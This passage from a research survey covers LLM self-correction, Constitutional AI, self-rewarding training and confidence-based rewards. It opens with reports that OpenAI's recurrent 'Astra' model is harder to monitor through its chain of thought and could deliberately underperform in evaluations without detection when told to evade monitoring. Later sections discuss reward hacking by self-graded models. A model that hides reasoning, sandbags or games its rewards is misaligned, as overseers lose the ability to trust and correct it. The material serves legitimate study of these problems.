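Looped transformers were a specialist subject until 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, used recurrent depth and would reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim rested on an anonymous source. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in activations that people can't read.

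Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that monitoring a model's chain of thought was becoming harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes to the architecture. Hashim observes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to his post. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would imply that it used some looping.

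Neither OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nor the data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's architecture. The overview does state that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

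None of this shows that looping is to blame. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would also need fewer written steps. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Pachocki, named several causes. Better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The summary of these findings doesn't mention looping or Astra.

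*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from the same week, describes a factor of two as fairly reassuring and gives three or four as a guess for the number of passes Astra makes. It argues that an ordinary model with 64 layers is no easier to monitor than one with 32 layers that runs twice. But it also cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, measured by the time a person would take. On that estimate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain and comes from open models, and according to the post, repeated layers probably add less than new ones.

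Pachocki's figure also leaves open whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of passes later, a question the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised, and whether the figure covers one token or a whole reply. The second question would matter if Astra shared its cache between passes, as Huginn can. So far, published models have moved towards fewer passes. According to an AI-written literature summary in the post, Huginn averaged 32 passes, Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest looped model at 20 billion parameters, uses two.

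Kahn says the main attraction is lower cost, and cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. Such savings are hard to explain by looping alone, because by Raschka's account a second pass through 22 layers takes about as much computation as 22 new layers. The clearer advantage is that a looped model needs less memory to reach a given quality.

### State-space and hybrid models

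Recurrence through time has also returned, in state-space models such as Mamba and in related designs such as RWKV and linear transformers. Instead of a cache that grows, each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. In a state-space model, the update has the form

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where xₜ is the layer's input and Aₜ and Bₜ determine how much of the old state to keep and how much of the input to add. The new state is a linear function of the old one, so software can combine many steps in parallel during training. The same simplicity limits what the recurrence can compute. Zhang and colleagues call a design recurrence-complete if it can represent any rule for getting from one state to the next. They find that RWKV and linear transformers are not, and that their depth stays fixed as the text grows, as in an ordinary transformer. The designs they rate as complete,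 which feed the full output of one step into the next, all give up parallel training. These newer models therefore have the fixed-size memory of an old recurrent network without its full depth.

When a recurrent model judges an answer, it works from a summary of the earlier text held in its state. Any confidence signal that formed at the end of the answer would have to remain in that state until the model was asked for a rating. Hybrid models reduce this problem by keeping some attention layers, which can still access individual earlier tokens. Jamba, a hybrid that AI21 Labs released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers.

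No direct test of calibration or self-checking seems to isolate the effect of any of these designs. Some would be easy to run. Researchers could measure the AUROC of Ouro's stated confidence after one, two, three and four passes, or check whether the number of passes predicts errors at all. Repeating the arithmetic experiment of Bertolazzi and colleagues on the same model would show whether a second pass catches errors that the first misses. For a state-space model, researchers could patch the state right after an answer and see whether the rating changes, and whether the effect fades as more text separates the answer from the request for a rating.

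## Written critique and revision without further training

A model can use a written critique to revise an answer, whereas a score alone does not change the answer. This requires only a sequence of prompts, with no change to the weights.

### Draft, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the standard loop. A single model carries out every step:

1. **Draft.** The prompt contains the task and a few examples of similar tasks with answers.
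2. **Critique.** The prompt contains the task, the draft, and examples of answers with feedback. Each example of feedback points to a specific fault and proposes a remedy.
3. **Revise.** The prompt contains the task, every draft and critique so far, and examples of answers improved in response to feedback.

The software repeats the last two steps up to four times, or stops when the critique signals that nothing needs fixing.

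Suppose the task is to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N, and the draft adds them one at a time. The critique notes that this is slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2. The model can then use the formula in its revision.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks. With GPT-4, the share of programs that ran faster rose from 27% to 36%, and revised dialogue replies beat the first versions in 75% of comparisons. Specific feedback mattered a lot on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43 with specific feedback, 31 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

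On school maths problems, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's critiques found nothing wrong with 94% of its maths answers. Gains exceeded five percentage points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so the main obstacle was finding the errors.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for agents that can attempt a task several times. An evaluator scores each attempt. The model then receives the attempt, the score and its earlier reflections, and writes a short note on what went wrong. It starts the next attempt afresh, with up to three of these notes in the prompt. In a text-based household game, an agent that had to examine a mug under a desk lamp picked up the mug first and failed. It wrote a note to find the lamp first, recorded where the lamp was, and succeeded on the second attempt. For factual questions, the evaluator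 compares the answer with the known correct one, and for programs it runs tests that the model itself wrote.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) replaces the critique with factual questions. Asked for politicians born in New York, a model might draft a list that includes Hillary Clinton. In a second prompt, the model sees the request and the draft and writes check questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other questions. The model then writes a corrected list from a final prompt that contains the draft and the answers.

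Only about 17% of the names in the first lists from Llama 65B were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. These figures measure different things, since a correct answer such as "Chicago" can show that a name doesn't belong on the list. The share of right names rose to 29% when the model wrote the check questions and answers in one go with the draft in view, and to 36% when it answered the questions in a separate prompt without the draft. The method worked mainly by deleting names. The average list went from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, but also from 0.59 right names to 0.38.

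### The dispute over whether it works

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. They tested revision without outside feedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | One revision | Two revisions |
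|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so a drop of 2.5 points is five questions. The wording of the request accounts for some of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked to "find problems" with their answers, which implies that there are some. The common-sense questions were multiple-choice with plausible wrong options, so a model looking for problems could easily switch to one of them. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to verify whether its maths answers were correct, its accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%.

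Huang and colleagues traced earlier successes to three flaws in the experiments. Some experiments, including Reflexion's tests on factual questions, stopped the revision once the answer matched the known correct one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7% under that rule. But the rule prevents the model from changing a right answer, and each retry on a multiple-choice question also rules out a wrong option.

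Another flaw was a weak first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, while the critique prompt asked which were missing. With these prompts, revision raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When the first prompt stated the requirement clearly, the share was 82% without revision, and revision lowered it to 75%. Finally, revision uses extra computation that could instead be used to generate more independent answers. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems, nine responses per problem gave 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

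Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned such objections into conditions for a fair test. To show that a model can correct itself unaided, researchers must use the same model and information throughout, write the best first prompt they can, and keep the correct answers out of the procedure. To show that revision is worth using, they must compare it with other methods that use a similar amount of computation. If the reviser has a search engine, the model should have one for its first answer too. A code interpreter is an exception, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

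By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no study up to May 2024 in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. Models could revise well when given reliable feedback but struggled to produce it themselves. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as the list questions in Chain-of-Verification, whose answers can be split into separate facts and checked one by one. Fine-tuning on large sets of feedback also worked. SCoRe, a later method, uses reinforcement learning to train models to revise.

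### The break-even rule

Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out when the repairs outweigh the damage. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after revision = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)r − as. This is positive when

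r / s > a / (1 − a)

For a = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so revision helps if the share of wrong answers it repairs is larger than the share of right answers it spoils. For a = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9. Suppose a model repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, a ratio of 6. If 500 of 1,000 first answers are right, it repairs 150 and spoils 25, so accuracy rises from 50% to 62.5%. If 900 are right, it repairs 30 and spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. When first answers are 90% accurate, a model that spoils more than one right answer in nine will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

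The rule explains why experiments that stop revising once the model reaches the known answer look so good. They set *s* to zero, so a single repair is enough for a gain. On school maths, 191 of GPT-4's 200 first answers were right, so by the same rule its repair rate had to be 21 times its spoiling rate to break even. Reitich points out that the fall to 183 correct answers is compatible with anything from no repairs and 8 spoiled answers to 9 repairs and 17 spoiled answers, so the published totals don't show how well GPT-4 repaired errors.

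*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) distinguishes between detecting, locating and fixing an error, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. If so, better models face a second disadvantage, because *r* tends to fall as the required ratio rises.

### Tests on newer models

More recent results are better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models from five families or tiers, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, revise their answers without outside feedback. The revised answers improved on the first ones in 31 of 35 comparisons, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant. The paper also reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so the break-even rule can be applied. In this table, the last two rates before the ratios are calculated from those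 counts.

| Model and task | Right at first | Right after revision | Wrong ones repaired | Right ones spoiled | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic formulas | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% | over 100 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.12 |

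All five models improved significantly on the logic task, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. A model can check its answer by substituting the values into the formula, so this result fits the exception that Kamoi and colleagues made for easily checked tasks. On the hard-reasoning benchmark, gains were also larger in the parts where two AI judges rated answers as easier to verify.

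The last row shows that a gain is not necessarily a sign of good judgement. On the expert questions, Haiku abandoned 77% of its right answers and still improved slightly, though not significantly. Because 89% of its first answers were wrong, almost any change had a chance of helping. Haiku also replaced about 99% of its clues in the word game Codenames, and its score fell.

Stav and colleagues' results show that revision can help, but not that it is the best use of the computation, because they didn't compare it with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation. Together with the gain that Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma 3 27B on trivia, the results also show that the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is no longer true in general. Gemini's gains were mostly small, perhaps because models that reason at length already correct many errors before giving their first answer.

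### The self-correction blind spot

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because nothing prompts it to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two causes by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply begins with the answer 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. The text is the same apart from the markers that show whose turn it is. A typical model corrects the error in the user's message but not the one in its own reply.

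Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (recovery rate for the model's error) / (recovery rate for the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, but only 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The model then has to continue from a word that often comes before a correction in its training text. In Qwen3-32B, the recovery rate rose from 4.5% to 79.3% with reasoning switched off, compared with 89.4% with reasoning switched on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Their training data is full of words like "Wait" and "However", while the median example in several ordinary fine-tuning sets contains none. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306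 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Tsui also averaged the difference in activations between the two versions and used it to steer two small models. Moving the activations towards the "user's error" side made the models correct themselves more often. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

The size of the effect depends on the test's design. Nobody asks the model to check its own reply, and it can end its turn, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui accepts that the test can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation. Most of the errors were also inserted deliberately. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, even when those errors were presented as a user's. Since every answer in the benchmark is wrong, it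 measures only repairs and can't show how many right answers "Wait" would turn wrong. This limitation matters for any model that is usually right.

### Test results, tools and a fresh context

Running tests on a program gives the model information that it didn't compute itself. A failed test shows that the program needs work, and a passed test is a reason to leave it alone, so good tests both raise *r* and lower *s*. Shinn and colleagues measured this by removing parts of Reflexion and testing it on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% at its first attempt and 68% with the full method. Without tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%, so the critique helped once the model had reliable information to write about.

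Reflexion can lower accuracy when the model writes poor tests for its own programs. On one set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. On another set, only about 1% of the passing programs were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80% to 91%.

Other outside help follows the same pattern. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains with and without external resources, but more consistent gains with them. Reitich had models solve the same 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. Solutions from the stronger Llama 3.2 raised Mistral's accuracy from 35% to 85%, while Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's from 84% to 67%. Even accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a repair. On *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complicated constraints, models received detailed descriptions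 of their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65% of the errors, and OpenAI's o3 fixed only 19%.

A fresh context removes text that might mislead the model, but it adds no information. In an example from Chain-of-Verification, a model's draft wrongly lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model is more likely to repeat the error if it can see the draft, and hiding the draft prevents this. A model reviewing a document still has to see the document, so a new session removes only the conversation that produced it.

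In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether that is enough, using Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 programs, documents and scripts with 150 planted errors. A review in a new session found 27% of the errors, compared with 28% for one review in the original session and 23% for a second review there. The new session also had fewer false alarms. On a measure combining errors found and false alarms, it clearly beat the second review, but its lead over the single review was not significant. Song had first reported an advantage over both, then withdrew part of the claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified.

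## Training a model on its own judgements

A revised answer helps only in the conversation where the model wrote it. To make the improvement last, developers have to change the weights, and they can use the model's own judgements to do so. They can fine-tune the model on the answers it judged best, apply direct preference optimisation to pairs of better and worse answers, or use the judgements as rewards in reinforcement learning. In each case, the judgements only determine which outputs become more likely, so if the model judges a wrong answer to be good, training makes similar errors more likely.

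### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed the best-known method of this kind to make an assistant less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmful replies with a model's judgements, guided by short written principles. They kept human labels for helpfulness. In the first stage, a model corrects its own replies:

1. **Answer.** A model trained only to be helpful receives a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. When a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
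2. **Critique.** The software adds an instruction based on one of 16 principles, chosen at random, such as to point out anything harmful or illegal in the reply. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. **Revise.** Another instruction tells the model to remove the harmful content. The new reply advises against hacking.
4. **Repeat.** The model critiques and revises its latest reply, for four rounds in all.
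5. **Fine-tune.** A pretrained model learns to give the revised replies directly after the original requests. The training text leaves out the critiques.

The team did this for about 183,000 requests, more than three quarters of which a model had written. They mixed in ordinary helpful replies to keep the trained model useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the first replies. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. This may be because the revision instruction already states what to change. In contrast, a model told only to correct a maths solution still has to find the error.

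In the second stage, a model compares replies. Bai and colleagues had first tested this ability on 438 pairs of replies. Large models that reasoned before choosing were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

For each request, the fine-tuned model from the first stage writes two replies. A separate feedback model, usually one that has only been pretrained, receives both replies and a principle for choosing between them. As with P(True), the software reads the probabilities of the reply labels, "(A)" and "(B)", and rescales them to sum to 1. If they are 0.56 and 0.14, the training target is 0.8 for the first reply and 0.2 for the second. A preference model learns from these targets and from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

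Training worked much better with probabilities such as 0.8 as labels than with labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned before judging, it nearly always committed to one reply, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The team therefore limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, so a label of 0.98 became 0.6. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

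Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. Too much training made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valued and worthy" to most replies to harmful requests.

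Anthropic still uses techniques that grew out of this method. In January 2026, it replaced its list of separate principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses this document to write data that can help train future versions, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, replies that follow it, and rankings of possible replies. The rankings resemble the second stage of the 2022 method, but Anthropic doesn't describe the process in detail, so outsiders can't tell how it uses them in training or how much weight it gives them relative to human labels.

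### A model that grades its own answers

The feedback model in Constitutional AI does not change while the assistant learns. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave both jobs to one model, based on Llama 2 70B. It first learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to a new prompt.
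2. It grades each answer from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the software averages the grades.
3. The software pairs the answer with the highest grade and the one with the lowest, and discards the pair if they tie.
4. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. The updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

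| | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School maths problems right | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions right | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

GPT-4 judged the wins in the first row. The researchers themselves also preferred the later models' answers in a smaller blind test. However, the answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher ratings. The model evidently learned to write answers that judges liked, but its accuracy on maths and factual questions fell slightly.

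The model also became a better judge, although the new data contained no examples of grading. But most of its skill at judging came from people. It matched human rankings in only 65.1% of pairs before it trained on grading examples that the team had selected for agreement with those rankings.

A judge that stops improving leaves the model open to reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one response, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the results. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model instead compares individual steps of its reasoning.

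Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used self-grading to train Kimi K2, a large open model released in 2025. For maths and programming, the reward came from checking the answer. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, K2 wrote several replies and then compared them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rules were meant to prevent reward hacking. For example, a reply could not begin by praising the question or explain why the reply itself was good.

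Training also updated the critic continually, using evidence of which replies were right on prompts with checkable answers. This should help the critic keep up as the replies change, but it is less clear how far practice on maths helps it judge a poem. K2's benchmark scores don't isolate this effect, because they reflect all of its training. The rubrics also forbade hedging and favoured a single clear answer, which could teach a model to sound more certain than it should.

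A critic can be good at finding faults and still be a poor source of reward. *RLVP* (2026) compared feedback from a fixed rule with feedback from a critic, which was the same model that was being trained. When every attempt at a task failed, so that the outcome gave no signal, training on the rule's feedback worked in every run. Training on the critic's feedback achieved nothing, even though the critic caught every violation that the rule caught. A critic with frozen weights failed in the same way, so *RLVP* attributes the failure to false alarms, which occurred at a rate of about 6%. If violations are rare, even this rate can make most penalties undeserved. Among 1,000 actions with 10 violations, for example, it would produce about 59 undeserved penalties and at most 10 correct ones.

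Better graders reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used graders of different strengths on medical and science tasks. With weak graders, rewards rose without a matching improvement in ratings from a panel of stronger models. Even with strong graders, answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and worse overall. Many rubric items give credit for including something, so training rewards a model for including more.

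### When a judge favours its own text

A model that grades text may favour its own writing, a tendency called self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, judge news summaries. Models that had learned to recognise their own text better also favoured it more strongly.

One explanation is familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues reported the same year that models scored low-perplexity text higher than people did, whoever had written it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so this bias would raise the text's score even if the model could not identify the text as its own.

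A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 using questions with known answers. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified, since their answers were more often right. However, they still tended to favour their own answers when they were wrong.

Tsui put the same wrong answer in the model's turn and in the user's, so differences in answer quality can't explain the self-correction blind spot. But the experiment measured whether models corrected the answer, not how they graded it.

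Generous grading is a different problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models grade their own answers from 1 to 10, and the most common grade was 10 for every model. This doesn't show self-preference, because the models didn't grade anyone else's answers for comparison. Generous grading does little harm to training on pairs as long as the grades still differ, since making every grade two points too high doesn't change which answers are best and worst. But if every answer gets a 10, the grades can't be used to pair a better answer with a worse one.

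Self-training usually compares only the model's own answers, so a bias against other authors has little effect. A bias towards familiar text matters more, because it makes the model's most predictable answers even more likely with each round of training.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Some methods reward predictability deliberately, on the theory that a model is more often right when it is confident. Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty as its only reward. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and the software compares them:

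advantage = (self-certainty of the solution − average for the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and applies the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nothing in the process checks the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers Qwen2.5-3B got right after training on 7,500 maths problems.

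| Reward | School maths | Harder maths | Writing programs | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matching the correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with self-certainty came close to training with correct answers on maths and did better on both programming tasks. But much of the improvement may not be due to better reasoning. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B got 0.2% of the school maths problems right before training with self-certainty and 71.1% after. It is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics without being shown any correct answers. Before training it often produced repetitive text, and training taught it to give coherent replies.

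The reward in the third row of the table comes from TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a 2025 method. The reward is 1 if a solution's final answer matches the most common one among the samples, and 0 otherwise. In the first Australian example, the eight answers that name Canberra would get 1 and the two that name Sydney would get 0. If Sydney had been the most common answer, training would have taught the model to say Sydney.

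He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, then

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. With β = 1, an answer that starts with 60% of the probability would have 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real training moves only part of the way at each step. But they proved that if the majority answer stays the same and its share keeps growing, the model ends up giving only that answer. They call this sharpening. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

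By this account, training can make a single attempt only as accurate as the initial majority vote. Training Qwen3-8B on its own votes could raise its single-attempt accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 68% to about 82%, the accuracy of its majority vote. To go further, the model would have to change its majority answer on some problems, for instance because of what it learned from other problems.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a similar reward in theory, the log-probability of a response. Despite the paper's name, this reward differs from the written grade in Yuan and colleagues' method, so the paper's guarantees apply more directly to training on confidence.

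### How the gains turn into losses

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked at least as well as rewarding the correct one. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried many training settings and five kinds of reward, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps.

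The form of the collapse depended on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, answers became too short. When it was average entropy or average log-probability per token, the model padded its answers with repetitive text. These scores have the same biases when people use them to rank answers, but training makes them worse because the model learns to produce more of whatever a biased score rewards. Training stayed stable longest with self-certainty and majority voting.

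Later experiments also found that the gains are fragile. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested both rewards on three pairings of model and subject. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in maths, stayed stable on maths problems with majority voting, and even in that pairing self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps. On programming tasks, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that sampling more solutions per problem made self-certainty rise faster without preventing the decline. A penalty for drifting slowed the decline but did not fully prevent it. Zhao and colleagues had limited their run on programming problems to 50 steps, which may have been too few for a collapse to appear.

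To see what the model was learning, He and colleagues trained it separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. Its most likely answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

Training with majority voting was stable on 32 or 128 problems but always led to reward hacking on 512 or more, even though every run had the same number of steps. Training on 32 problems where nearly all the majority answers were wrong still improved results on two maths competitions. The model can't have improved by learning those answers, but it may have picked up more general habits, such as committing to its preferred answer, which help on problems where that answer is right.

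*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for the effect of training set size. Some changes to the weights affect only one problem, while others shift all answers in the same direction, for example towards a particular format or number. Every problem reinforces a shared change, so its advantage grows with the size of the training set. Eventually the model may collapse into giving much the same answer to everything, which earns a perfect score for agreement. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with size because it tests the cause directly.

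Researchers are trying to keep such rewards useful for longer. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares detailed profiles of self-certainty across several responses, uses the result selectively, and reports better performance than earlier methods. Its rewards still come entirely from the model's own probabilities, so they don't detect errors the model makes consistently.

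Developers could use the time a model takes to collapse to choose which model to train. In tests on seven models, He and colleagues found that those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from training on correct answers. Measuring the time to collapse required no correct answers and took less than a fifth as many tokens as full training.

### What the generation-verification gap allows

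For self-training to improve a model's answers, its judgements have to favour good answers over bad ones. Song and colleagues measure how far they do with a version of the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy after filtering by the judge − accuracy before filtering

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. Acting as the judge, it then approves 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 approved answers, 71% are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, so the gap is 11 percentage points. The gap is zero for a judge that approves everything, and zero on average for one that approves at random.

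After filtering, the model trains to imitate the approved answers. If its new accuracy differs from theirs by at most ε, then

gap − ε ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ gap + ε

Song and colleagues state the lower limit, and the upper limit follows from the same condition. If training copies the approved answers closely, ε is small and one round can add little more than the gap. A round can add more if the model also learns something besides which answers are right. In their experiments, two models exceeded the upper limit because they had learned to use the answer format that the grading software required.

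They measured the gap for pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The smallest models had almost no gap on maths problems under nearly every method of judging. In larger models, the gap grew with the computation used in pretraining when measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, if the model reasoned before giving a score. The table shows results for Qwen2 on factual questions and small sudoku puzzles, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

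| Model | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The tiny gaps on factual questions are expected, because a recalled fact leaves a model little to check. The gap may be larger in newer models, since Gemma 3 27B improved its trivia answers by revising them, although revising is not the same as filtering. By contrast, a completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but only the largest models benefited, which suggests that even an easy check can be too hard for a small model.

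The gap also shrinks when the process is repeated. When Song and colleagues tested this on school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, in models of all sizes. The answers also became less varied. The trained model was more likely than before to get at least one answer right in a few attempts at a question, but less likely to do so in many attempts. The judge may have rejected rare correct answers, which then disappeared from the model's output. The gap was wider when the judge was a stronger model, or when the answers came from a weaker one. K2's critic likewise had outside information to learn from, in its case checked answers.

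Where a model can check its work, its own verdicts can be a better reward than its confidence. He and colleagues had two small Qwen3 models solve CountDown puzzles and then judge whether each solution reached the target. Training on these verdicts worked much better than training on confidence, measured as average log-probability. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own leniency, but their accuracy recovered and the solutions kept improving. The method still required a model that could follow the checking instructions. The pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model improved with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% of puzzles solved to more than 80%.

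## Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to check its work

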